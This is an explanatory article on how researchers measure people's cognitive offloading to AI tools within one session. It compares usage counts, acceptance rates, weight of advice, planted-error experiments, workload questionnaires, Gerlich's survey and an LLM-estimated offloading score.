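# Cognitive offloading to AI systems and how to measure it within a single session

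## What is cognitive offloading, and what counts as a session?

Cognitive offloading means handing some of the mental work of a task to something outside one's head. The finished work often doesn't show how much a person handed over. For example, two programmers might submit equally good code, even though one gave the whole assignment to a chatbot and submitted what came back, while the other split it into parts, asked the chatbot about some of them, and checked each answer before using it. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to explain why they measure how people work with AI coding tools as well as what they produce.

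*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which programmers were asked to complete two small tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half had an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. Four participants had the assistant write all their code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others used it in nearly the same way but also asked follow-up questions about how the code worked, and they averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to support conclusions about programmers in general, and the participants chose their own way of working.

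The usual definition of cognitive offloading comes from psychology. Risko and Gilbert's (2016) review, *Cognitive Offloading*, defines it as physical action that changes "the information processing requirements of a task so as to reduce cognitive demand". Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) distinguishes offloading onto the body, such as tilting one's head, from offloading into the world, such as saving a password on a computer. Using an AI system is offloading into the world.

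How much thinking a person can offload depends on the aid. In the Psychonomic Society's interview *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Gilbert gives the example of a shopping list, which stores the items so that the shopper need not remember them. The shopper has already decided what to buy. A calculator also carries out an operation, but its user still has to know which numbers to enter and what to do with the result. A chatbot can take over those parts too. Someone who asks it to plan a week of dinners gets the choice of dishes, the quantities and the shopping list, and can then ask whether the plan is a good one.

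Lodge and Loble (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* that a to-do list holds information, while AI can also take on analysis, synthesis and creation. In *PAUSE*, a paper about a self-reflection questionnaire for chatbot users, Alam (2026) writes that people now delegate "the thinking itself".

The change makes offloading harder to measure. In *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (Boldt and Gilbert, 2019), participants dragged ten numbered circles off a screen in order, while remembering that three of them had to leave by a different edge from the rest. They could offload the remembering by placing those three next to their assigned edges in advance, and the experimenters could count how often they set these reminders. A message to a chatbot has no fixed size, since it may ask for the name of one function or for an entire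 program.

### Reliance, overreliance and surrender

*Reliance* is the extent to which a person, or an AI agent, uses an outside system's output in place of its own work. It differs from offloading, which concerns effort rather than output, though the two usually rise together. Padmakumar and colleagues in effect treat them as one, defining reliance by how the user and the tool divide the planning, execution and verification of a task. But a person can rely on a tool's reply and save very little effort, if wording the request and checking the reply take as long as the job itself would have. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants may have come near this. They spent up to 11 minutes of a 35-minute task composing queries, and on average the group with the assistant was not significantly faster than the group without it.

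Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that trust influences whether people intend to rely on a system, but so does the wish to save time or reduce workload. A person in a hurry may submit an answer they do not much believe. Asking people how much they trust a chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

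*Overreliance* has a fairly settled meaning in research on decision aids. It means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating a decision one should not have delegated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI system's mistaken diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. The opposite failure, underreliance, is ignoring correct advice.

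Both ideas work best where there is a right answer to compare with. Much of what people ask chatbots for has none, and even correct output can leave the user worse off in other ways. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore tie overreliance to a goal that somebody has to state first. In their study, the goal is for programmers to understand the code they submit, so a programmer with flawless code can still have relied too much. This wider sense, reliance that harms a stated goal, also covers the doctor's case. Whether a behaviour counts as overreliance then depends on the goal. Having a chatbot write a whole script may be sensible for someone who will run it once, but a mistake for someone who must maintain it for years.

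Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, added the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. In their account, a person who offloads starts to reason, consults the AI, takes the reply back into their own reasoning and then answers. A person who surrenders gives the question a brief glance at most, consults the AI and adopts its reply. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, describing surrender as a case where the output "supersedes rather than supports" the user's judgment.

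Surrender and overreliance overlap but are not the same. Someone who copies a correct answer without reading it has surrendered, but has not overrelied in the decision-aid sense, because the answer was correct. Overreliance can also occur without surrender, as when someone examines a wrong answer carefully and is convinced by it. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is statistically better than oneself can be the best available policy. Their experiments, in which they sometimes had the assistant give wrong answers, are relevant to how well acceptance works as a measure.

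Researchers disagree about whether surrender is a form of offloading or an alternative to it. Shaw and Nave reserve "offloading" for the deliberate delegation of a discrete task, as with a calculator. *Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)*, a study of mathematics learners, adopts this distinction. It reports a loss of retained knowledge with generative AI, and argues that calculators and spreadsheets caused no such loss because they left the reasoning to the student. But under Risko and Gilbert's definition, surrender is an extreme case of offloading, since copying an answer unread reduces cognitive demand at least as much as using a calculator does. The broader definition is more practical for measurement. Whether a person's own reasoning stayed active is very hard to observe from outside, so researchers whose definition depended on it would be unable to tell whether they had observed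 offloading. Researchers can instead measure how much work moved to the AI, and treat the person's scrutiny of its output as a separate question.

Offloading is not harmful in itself. In Boldt and Gilbert's experiment, people remembered more of their intentions when they set reminders. Lodge and Loble distinguish beneficial from detrimental offloading by whether the learner needed to do the work themselves. A student who has AI check an essay's grammar can give more attention to the argument, but asking AI for the whole essay skips the effort that would have built the knowledge.

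Trials have found that using AI can either raise or lower people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, where access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. It also describes trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, where assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The gains were concentrated among those who asked for explanations of concepts, and the losses among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so these comparisons may partly reflect differences between the people.

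### What a session is

For a person, a *session* is one continuous stretch of work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, for example, a session consisted of a warm-up exercise, up to 35 minutes of coding, a quiz and a survey, and took 58.5 minutes on average. A *within-session measure* uses only data from one session. This includes data from a test at the end, so their quiz counts even though the participants had stopped using the AI by then.

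An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, often using other software. Its session is one run, which lasts until something clears its working context, the text the model can take into account at a given moment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat that this is a problem for long projects because they do not fit into one context and "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

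The literature has no standard definition of a session. Padmakumar and colleagues gave participants a limit of either one hour or four, and four hours is long enough to include a break. Boldt and Gilbert's online task took 34 minutes on average, but the longest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and is unlikely to have been continuous work. Alam uses "session" both for the time a page stays loaded in a web browser and for one of several numbered visits in a writing study.

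Usage varies as much for agents. *Claude Managed Agents (2026)*, a guide to Anthropic's hosting platform, defines a session as a running agent at work on a specific task. Such a session need not begin and end with a single context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the software around it. An agent is still on the same task after a reset, so its work could be counted as one session or two.

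Counting two is better for measuring offloading, because the reset is the point at which the agent loses what it had worked out. It also brings out a difference between agents and people. A person leaves a session with whatever they learned in it. An agent keeps nothing by default, unless it has written something down: Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, lets Claude save files that persist from one session to the next. (Notes that one agent writes for another to read are a separate matter, with measurement problems of their own.)

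A *cross-session effect* is a change in ability or habit that is still present when a later session begins. *Deskilling*, the loss of a skill or the failure to acquire it because an aid does the work, is the effect that worries people most. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly reserve "overreliance" for failures of judgment in particular instances and use "overdependence" for a pattern that develops with extended use. Guingrich and colleagues also look for persistence in their work on people who adopt beliefs from an AI system. One of their conditions is that the belief continues to guide the person after the original conversation. A low quiz score at the end of an hour does not show a lasting effect, because the programmer may have learned little that day but may make it up the next morning.

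### Four things a study may measure

A researcher studying offloading within a session may want to measure any of four things: how much work the person hands over, what kind of work it is, what the person does with the output, and what the person can do afterwards. Padmakumar and colleagues measured all four in the same 40 software developers, so their study is useful for comparing them.

The amount of offloading is the hardest to measure. To say that a programmer handed over half of the work, one must know how much work there would have been without the AI, but a recording of the session shows only the steps the programmer actually took. Padmakumar and colleagues estimate the unaided work by constructing a *counterfactual workflow*, the steps that an average user would have taken to do the same job without the AI. Their *offloading score* is the fraction of those steps that the AI saved.

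A user's requests show what kind of work they are offloading. Padmakumar and colleagues sort requests into high-level planning, low-level execution, feedback seeking and coordination, with another category for everything else. Two programmers might save the same number of steps even though one hands over the design of the program and the other only the typing. A session records the requests directly, but someone still has to decide which category a message such as "make this better" belongs in.

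A recording of the screen and keyboard also shows much of what people do with the output, such as whether they reuse it unchanged, adapt it, question or debug it, or reject it and do the step themselves. It does not show silent reading, so a programmer who reads a function line by line, finds nothing wrong and pastes it in can leave much the same record as one who pastes it in unread. One session can therefore show directly that a person adopted an answer, but it often cannot show whether they surrendered to it.

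Measuring what a person can do afterwards requires a test, and the choice of test matters. Padmakumar and colleagues asked each developer ten questions about how their own program met its specifications. Shen and Tamkin asked participants about the library in general, which is closer to testing whether they had acquired a skill. Both tests measure performance directly, but only minutes after the work.

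People who offload more work to an AI do not always understand it less. In Padmakumar and colleagues' study, 11 of the 40 developers had moderate to high offloading scores and still answered the questions about their programs well. Five of the 11 reported that they had used the AI for features they did not know how to build.

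## Do usage counts, accepted answers or questionnaires measure offloading?

Researchers often use usage counts, accepted answers and questionnaires to study offloading because these data are easy to collect. Chat software records how many prompts a person sends, an experimenter can check whether a participant's answer matches the AI's, and a questionnaire takes only a few minutes to fill in. All three are related to offloading, but none measures how much of the work a person handed over.

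### Usage counts

The usual counts are the number of prompts, the minutes spent in the tool, and the share of the AI's text or code that the person keeps. If someone never opens the tool, these counts correctly show that they offloaded nothing to it. Once someone uses it, the counts are hard to interpret, because one prompt can ask for far more than another.

Suppose Maya and Tom each write a report on whether their town should close a street to cars. Each sends five prompts, spends 20 minutes in the chatbot and keeps 80% of the text it produces. Maya first reads the traffic figures, decides the street should close only at weekends, and outlines her argument in five points. She then uses each prompt to have the chatbot turn one point into a paragraph. Tom starts by asking for a complete report with a recommendation, then uses his other four prompts to ask for a shorter version, a more formal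 tone, a new title and a summary. Their usage counts are identical, but Maya offloaded only the wording, while Tom also offloaded the reading, the decision and the structure.

Counts can even rank people in the wrong order. If Tom had accepted the first draft, he would have sent one prompt while Maya sent five, and he would have looked like the lighter user. If he had rewritten every sentence but kept the chatbot's recommendation and structure, the share of text kept would have fallen to almost nothing. In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) points out that counts of finished work, such as merged code changes and closed tickets, do not separate code that an engineer built and understands from code that an AI agent built and the engineer merely approved.

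A count is more informative when every use of the AI involves about the same amount of work. Shaw and Nave gave people short puzzles with single answers, so asking the assistant about one usually meant receiving the whole solution. In two experiments, they separated participants who consulted it at most once from those who consulted it at least twice. In the second experiment, among people with no time limit, the frequent users answered 80.0% of questions correctly when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The other group's accuracy did not differs significantly between the two cases. A simple count was enough to identify the people whose answers depended on the AI, but essays and computer programs don't divide naturally into units like these puzzles.

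### Accepted and rejected answers

A second approach is to look at what people do with the AI's answer. Researchers on decision aids commonly cross two questions, whether the person accepted the answer and whether it was right:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The person rejects** | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

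The overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether a person accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time would be scored as behaving appropriately 95% of the time, even without reading anything. A more useful measure is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong answers. This difference is zero for a person who accepts everything, however good the AI is, and 100 percentage points for a person who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one.

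Another difficulty is that a matching answer does not prove that the AI influenced anyone, since the person may have reached the same answer alone. Researchers can deal with this by asking for an answer before they show the AI's advice, and then asking again. When the answers are numbers, they can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

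For example, a person estimates that a jar holds 40 sweets. The AI suggests 60, and the person changes the estimate to 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75, so the person moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means that the person kept the original estimate, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted the AI's.

This measure does not require a correct answer, so it suits many of the questions people ask chatbots. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisors, notes that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer. A researcher could still ask participants to rate from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to tell a particular lie, show them the AI's view and ask them to rate it again. The weight would measure how far they moved toward the AI's view, but not whether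 the change was wise.

The formula is unreliable when the initial answer is close to the advice. If someone starts at 58, receives advice of 60 and ends at 63, the weight is 2.5, although all three numbers are nearly the same. If the initial answer equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

A more serious problem for studying offloading is that participants must form an opinion before they see the AI's answer. People who would normally hand over the whole question have to do some of the work themselves. Weight of advice therefore measures how far the AI moves an existing opinion, and it cannot detect a decision not to form one. A weight of 0.75 also does not show how the person arrived at 55. They may have counted the sweets again or just picked a number near the AI's.

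### Shaw and Nave's experiments

Shaw and Nave compared people who had an AI assistant with people who had none, without asking for an initial answer, and controlled whether the assistant was right. Their questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each item has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known item of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

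In the first experiment, 359 participants each answered seven questions in a laboratory. For 238 of them, the survey page included an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. The other 121 had no assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the obvious but wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

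Participants with an assistant consulted it on 54.4% of the questions where it was set to be right and 52.8% of those where it was set to be wrong. They answered 71.0% of questions correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without an assistant. The differences in accuracy include questions on which participants didn't open the chat, so the effect of consulting the assistant was larger. If having it on the page made no difference by itself, each consultation of a faulty assistant lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 27 percentage points (the 14.3-point drop divided by 0.528).

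Because access to the assistant and its errors were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the AI's answers changed people's own. The acceptance rates are harder to interpret. The table below gives them for all three experiments, counting only questions on which the participant consulted the assistant.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (percentage points) |
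|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

In most conditions, people followed the assistant's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones, but some of them would have made the same mistakes alone. The wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, so a participant who thought "ten cents", asked the assistant and read "ten cents" counts as having followed it, even though the assistant's answer changed nothing. This probably happened fairly often, since more than half of all answers were wrong in the group without an assistant. The accuracy comparison avoids this problem because that group shows how often people make these mistakes on their own.

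The last row of the table suggests that acceptance also depends on what is at stake. In the third experiment, which 450 people completed online, some participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the assistant gave them, compared with 20.0% in the group without bonuses or feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The feedback may have worked partly by revealing how unreliable this assistant was. Either way, an acceptance rate from an unpaid puzzle is a poor guide to how the same people would treat advice about their savings.

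Shaw and Nave also pooled their data, 9,593 answers from 1,372 people, and classified every case in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. In 73.2% of these cases the person gave the AI's answer, and Shaw and Nave called this surrender. In 19.7% the person rejected the AI's answer and answered correctly, and in 7.1% the person rejected it but was still wrong. The 73.2% excludes the many trials on which people never consulted the assistant. Osmani misquotes it as the share of all trials with a wrong AI on which people accepted its answer. In the first experiment, people followed the AI on 79.8% of the trials where they consulted it and it was wrong, which is about 42% of all trials where it was wrong.

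The labels also fit poorly with the usual meaning of offloading. Shaw and Nave call the 19.7% "cognitive offloading", but these people rejected the AI's answer and found the right one, so the AI probably saved them very little work. By this classification, "offloading" rose to 37.1% with the bonus and feedback and fell to 6.2% under time pressure. These changes are easier to understand as changes in how often people successfully checked the AI's answer. The surrender label depends entirely on the final answer, so it includes people who examined the AI's explanation and were convinced by it.

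### Planted errors in longer tasks

Researchers can also plant errors, which means making the AI wrong on purpose, in tasks that resemble ordinary work. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people from two universities. (This is not the Liu team that ran the trials with 1,222 participants.) Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 for three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and collected information for a trip to Copenhagen.

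The researchers gave the chatbot a wrong ranking for the survival task, 11 altered facts for the article and 20 false details for the trip, such as incorrect admission prices. They told it to defend these errors if anyone questioned them. For the article and the trip, a participant's overreliance score was the fraction of the planted errors that appeared in the submitted work. For the survival task, it was the difference between the participant's ranking scores with and without the chatbot, rescaled to the range found among participants.

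The first of these scores has a denominator of 11 or 20, however much a participant writes. Someone who writes a very short summary has room for only a few errors, and so can get a low score without having checked anything.

Liu and colleagues examined whether the way people work can reveal overreliance as it happens. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. They cut these records into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar segments, and looked for groups whose members had unusually high or low overreliance scores.

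In the trip task, high scorers often copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, usually whole paragraphs, without editing the text. Low scorers pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. In the survival task, high scorers went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked, while low scorers read its reply once and then ranked the items on their own. Low scorers also tended to read the instructions before turning to the chatbot. When summarising the article, low scorers corrected individual words and phrases, whereas high scorers scrolled quickly to an obvious place on the page and pasted a long block.

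In the fifth pattern, the most useful for judging usage counts, nine people in the survival task paused for a long time and then wrote and rewrote questions to the chatbot, such as why salt tablets would be useful. This pattern appeared only in groups with high overreliance, although it looks like careful work. One participant described asking for the results and explaining the points of disagreement, then said of the chatbot, "it convinced me". These people sent extra prompts and spent extra time because they had doubts, but they raised those doubts with the same chatbot that had made the error. A high prompt count can therefore come from someone who is checking badly as well as from someone who is not checking at all.

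These patterns are leads for further research, not yet a measure. Of 154 groups of segments, 54 passed the researchers' tests of consistency, and only 18 of those had clearly high or low scores. Some contained very few people. Each segment also received the score for the whole task, so the analysis cannot link a particular paste to a particular error. Liu and colleagues write that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance, and that the time limit may have caused some of the hurried behaviour. They also told participants to use the chatbot, so the study did not measure how much people would choose to hand over.

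### Why planted errors measure checking

If an error planted in the AI's output appears in the finished work, the person took that content from the AI and did not correct it. Correct output provides no such evidence. Suppose two students ask a chatbot to summarise an article and receive a perfect summary. One reads the article and checks the summary against it before submitting, while the other submits the summary unread. Both get an overreliance score of zero because neither summary contains an error, even though the second student left all of the reading to the AI.

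With a good AI system, most offloading will consist of accepting correct answers. This matters for deskilling, because a learner who copies correct solutions misses the same practice as one who copies wrong ones. An experiment like Shaw and Nave's can detect some of this offloading by comparing groups. Accuracy was 71.0% with a correct assistant and 45.8% without one, so many people took answers from the AI that they would not have found alone. But the comparison cannot show whether a particular person's correct answer came from the AI, or how much thought that person gave it before accepting it.

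Whether a person catches an AI's error depends on what they know as well as on how much they hand over. Someone who has lived in Copenhagen may let a chatbot plan an entire trip there and still notice an invented museum immediately. A first-time visitor may choose every stop, ask the chatbot only for ticket prices and miss a wrong one. The former resident offloaded much more but would score better on catching errors.

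The errors also have to be much more frequent than in normal use. If a chatbot were wrong on 2% of questions, a session of 50 questions would contain one error on average, too few to calculate a meaningful acceptance rate. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time. People who notice several errors may become more suspicious than they are with their usual chatbot, so the experiment could underestimate how readily they normally accept answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors do not fully reproduce natural ones. A chatbot that defends every mistake may also be more persuasive than one that sometimes corrects itself when challenged, although the researchers point out that real models often stick to their errors too.

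Offloading can do harm without causing errors. In creative writing, for instance, Liu and colleagues expect overreliance to produce less original or more uniform work, which a count of false statements would miss.

### Questionnaires about effort and dependence

Offloading reduces mental effort, so asking people how much effort they made might reveal it. The standard questionnaire for this is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA developed to study the workload of people such as pilots. After a task, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare these six aspects in pairs, choosing which contributed more to the workload, and their choices determine how much each rating counts. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average of the ratings, called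 the raw TLX.

*Prompt-with-Me* (2025), a study of a tool that helps programmers manage prompts to AI models, reports raw scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Mental demand averaged 29.55, effort 23.64, physical demand 20.45, frustration 19.55, time pressure 17.27 and performance 15.91. (A low performance score means people thought they had done well.) The mean of the six is 21.06, and the study concludes that the tool imposed only a light cognitive load. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for mental demand that runs from about 15 to 45.

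A low workload score can support the claim that a tool is easy to use, but it cannot show that the tool took over any mental work, because the task may have been easy to begin with. To study offloading, a researcher would need to compare ratings of similar tasks done with and without the AI. The ratings for mental demand and effort are more relevant than the overall average, which gives physical demand the same weight.

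Even a clear drop in reported effort may mean that the AI did the difficult part, or that the person lowered their standards and stopped checking. People can also misjudge their own work with AI. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, reports that in a trial by the evaluation organisation METR, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Asking people directly how they divided the work does not solve the problem either. Among Padmakumar and colleagues' 40 developers, answers to such a question correlated at only 0.23 with the offloading score.

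Other questionnaires cover dependence on AI in general. Alam describes the AI Dependence Scale (AIDep-22), which includes a section on cognitive dependence, and SAID, which is for secondary-school students. In Alam's own self-check, PAUSE, people report how often they did certain things in the last two weeks and get a score from 0 to 100 in each of four areas, such as reasoning and creativity. Some questions are worded in the opposite direction so that people who tend to agree with everything don't automatically get a high score. Alam presents PAUSE as an aid to reflection, with no evidence yet that its scores are reliable or valid.

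A question about the last two weeks does not measure what happened in one session, because a person may depend heavily on AI for emails and still have written today's report alone. Dependence scales can help researchers describe their participants or find out whether people with certain habits behave differently in an experiment, but researchers still need a record of the session itself.

### Gerlich's survey

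The best-known survey on this subject is *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025). It covers 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited mainly through social media. They answered 23 questions, mostly on six-point scales, about themselves, their AI use, their cognitive offloading and their critical thinking. People who reported using AI more also reported more offloading (a correlation of 0.72) and less critical thinking (−0.68). Gerlich concludes that AI use reduces critical thinking, partly by increasing offloading.

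All eight questions in the critical-thinking section of the questionnaire, which the paper prints in full, ask people to describe themselves, for example how often they compare information from several sources or how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. The questionnaire does not test their thinking, although Gerlich describes this section as based partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people evaluate arguments and solve problems. Someone with high standards may notice every time they failed to check a source, and so rate themselves lower than a careless reader would.

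The offloading questions are mostly about older technology. They cover how often people use search engines like Google, whether they use a phone to remember things, whether finding information has become faster, and how likely they are to search online for an answer before trying to work it out. None measures what a person offloaded to an AI system on a particular task.

Even with better questions, a correlation between two self-reports would not show that AI use weakens thinking. *Cognitive Debt* raises the possibility that the cause runs the other way, with weaker critical thinkers being more attracted to AI tools. A third factor, such as age, may also influence both answers. In the survey, younger people reported more AI use and less critical thinking. If people become more careful with sources as they get older, and also happen to use less AI, a survey of all ages would find a negative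 correlation even if AI had no effect on anyone. Gerlich used a regression analysis to adjust for other factors, but the published predictors include education and not age.

Gerlich also reports a mediation analysis, which divides the association between AI use and critical thinking into a part that passes through offloading (−0.25) and a part that does not (−0.17). The method assumes that AI use comes first, offloading second and critical thinking last. Gerlich's data cannot test that order because each participant gave all their answers at the same time.

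Two tables in the paper also give different correlations for the same pairs of variables. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.68 in one table and −0.49 in the other. For offloading and critical thinking, the values are −0.75 and −0.48. In *Correction* (2025), Gerlich replaced a table that had appeared twice by mistake and stated that the conclusions were unaffected, but the corrected paper still contains both sets of correlations.

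Both tables show a negative relationship, so the survey does give a reason to investigate further. Gerlich suggests experiments that vary how much people use AI and measure any change in their critical thinking. Such experiments would need to give participants problems to solve, because participants' descriptions of their own habits could change while their ability stayed the same.

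## How can the share of work handed over be calculated from a recording?

The offloading score depends on an estimate of the work a person would have done without AI, which a recording doesn't show. Padmakumar and colleagues use a language model to make this estimate. They turn the recording into a list of steps, have the model replace each AI-assisted step with the steps the person would have needed without AI, and compare the totals for the two lists.

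### From a recording to a list of steps

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares people and AI agents on the same tasks and introduces software for *workflow induction*, the first stage. The software logs every mouse and keyboard action and takes a screenshot with each one. Recordings of people in the study averaged 5,831 actions. Merging runs of keypresses and scrolling reduced this to 981, but it is still hard to tell from a single click what someone is trying to do.

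The software next splits the recording into separate activities. It compares each screenshot with the one before, pixel by pixel, and cuts where the picture changes sharply, for example when someone switches from a browser to a code editor. This makes too many cuts, because zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels. A language model therefore joins neighbouring segments that have the same aim. In a spreadsheet, for example, it combines widening a column, making the header bold and adding borders into a single step of formatting the sheet.

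The offloading score depends on the size of the steps because it is based on the number of steps. If the software cut a stretch of manual coding into 20 steps instead of 10, the AI's share would look smaller even though the person had done the same work. When Wang and colleagues had a language model check the steps from people's recordings, 92.8% matched their descriptions and 83.8% were clearly distinct from their neighbours, so about one step in six may have repeated part of the step beside it.

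### Filling in the missing work

Call the number of recorded steps *n*. Padmakumar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to find the steps that involved an AI tool and rewrite each one as the steps a person without AI would have taken to reach the same result. The model receives each step with the steps around it. The researchers instructed it to write steps about as large as the neighbouring ones, so neither a single keystroke nor "wrote entire file" is acceptable. The instructions describe an average user and don't account for this particular developer's skill.

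The recorded manual steps and the model's replacements together make up the counterfactual workflow. If it has *m* steps, then:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a programmer's session has ten steps. She does eight by hand and uses a chatbot for the other two, one to write a function that saves recipes and one to adapt the page for phones. The model estimates that an average person would have needed four steps for the function and six for the page. The counterfactual workflow then has 8 + 4 + 6 = 18 steps, and the score is (18 − 10) / 18 = 0.44. By this estimate, the AI saved her 44% of the steps she would have needed without it, although only 20% of her recorded steps involved AI.

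The score is zero if the AI saved no steps. It can come close to 1 but never reach it, since asking the AI for something takes at least one step.

On their project page, Padmakumar and colleagues show two moments from real sessions. In one, a developer accepted an AI tool's changes to make a game fit on phone screens, mostly by clicking "Accept all". The model replaced this step with nine, including finding the style files, editing them and testing the game at several screen sizes. In the other, a developer asked an AI how to add a button that fetches recipes, and read its plan. The model replaced this with seven steps.

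In the recipe example, the counterfactual workflow counts much of the work twice, once as work the AI saved and once as work the developer did. Two of the seven replacement steps are planning (reading the recipe service's documentation and deciding where the new code should go), and the other five are writing the code, restarting the server and testing the button. But the AI supplied only a plan, and the recording shows the developer then starting to write the code and testing it.

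The page shows five recorded steps from this part of the session. With seven replacement steps, the counterfactual workflow has 4 + 7 = 11 steps, so the score is (11 − 5)/11, or 0.55. If only the two planning steps count as saved, the total is 4 + 2 = 6 and the score is (6 − 5)/6, or 0.17. One example cannot show how common the problem is, although the phone-screen example also includes testing that the developer went on to do.

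Another difficulty is that AI also creates work. Wang and colleagues found that people who used AI to automate whole tasks spent more of their time reviewing and debugging, and took 17.7% longer than people who worked without it, while those who used it for particular steps were 24.3% faster. If a programmer repairs the AI's code by hand, the counterfactual workflow still includes the repair, even though she wouldn't have needed it without AI. Suppose three of the eight manual steps in the recipe programmer's session were such repairs. Without AI she would have needed 15 steps instead of 18, so the AI saved her only five, and the score should be 5/15, or 0.33. The formula also cannot produce a negative score, because the model replaces each AI-assisted step with at least one other step. A session in which the AI created more work than it saved would still score zero or above.

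METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a similar method but tries to exclude this extra work. A language model reads a transcript of a coding session and estimates how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. Its instructions exclude time for setting up the agent, fixing trivial bugs that the agent introduced, and doing work that the user rejected. Researchers could add similar exclusions to the offloading score.

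### Labels for the request and the reply

Padmakumar and colleagues also label each AI-assisted step in two ways, because a score of 0.44 does not show what kind of work the programmer handed over.

One label describes the kind of work, using categories adapted from Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1981 model of how people write. Choosing how to store data is planning, writing a function is execution, interpreting an error message is feedback, and deciding to postpone a repair is coordination. The other label describes whether the developer reused the reply directly, adapted it, questioned or debugged it, or rejected it.

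GPT-5.2 assigned both labels. On 100 sampled steps for each label, it agreed with human programmers 80% of the time about the kind of work and 81% of the time about the use of the reply. Pairs of programmers agreed with each other 78% and 84% of the time, so the model did about as well as a person. (The paper also gives values of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.803 and 0.854. Ordinary kappa can never be higher than the raw agreement, so some of these figures must be wrong or the researchers used another version of the statistic.)

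The instructions tell the model to use the "reject" label whenever the later steps contain no clear sign of the AI's reply, and not to assume any learning that the developer's actions don't show. A developer who asks how a library works, understands the explanation and carries on could therefore receive the same label as one who throws away bad code.

These labels do not affect the score. The model also writes replacement steps for rejected replies, and Padmakumar and colleagues report that rejected replies had about as many replacement steps as replies that developers reused directly. Replies that developers questioned or debugged had the most. A developer who asks for a function, finds it useless and writes it herself may therefore be counted as having offloaded it.

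### Are the estimated steps realistic?

The score depends heavily on the length of the replacements. If the model had estimated two and three steps in the recipe programmer's session instead of four and six, the total would have been 13 and the score 3/13, or 0.23. Both estimates could describe sensible ways of doing the work.

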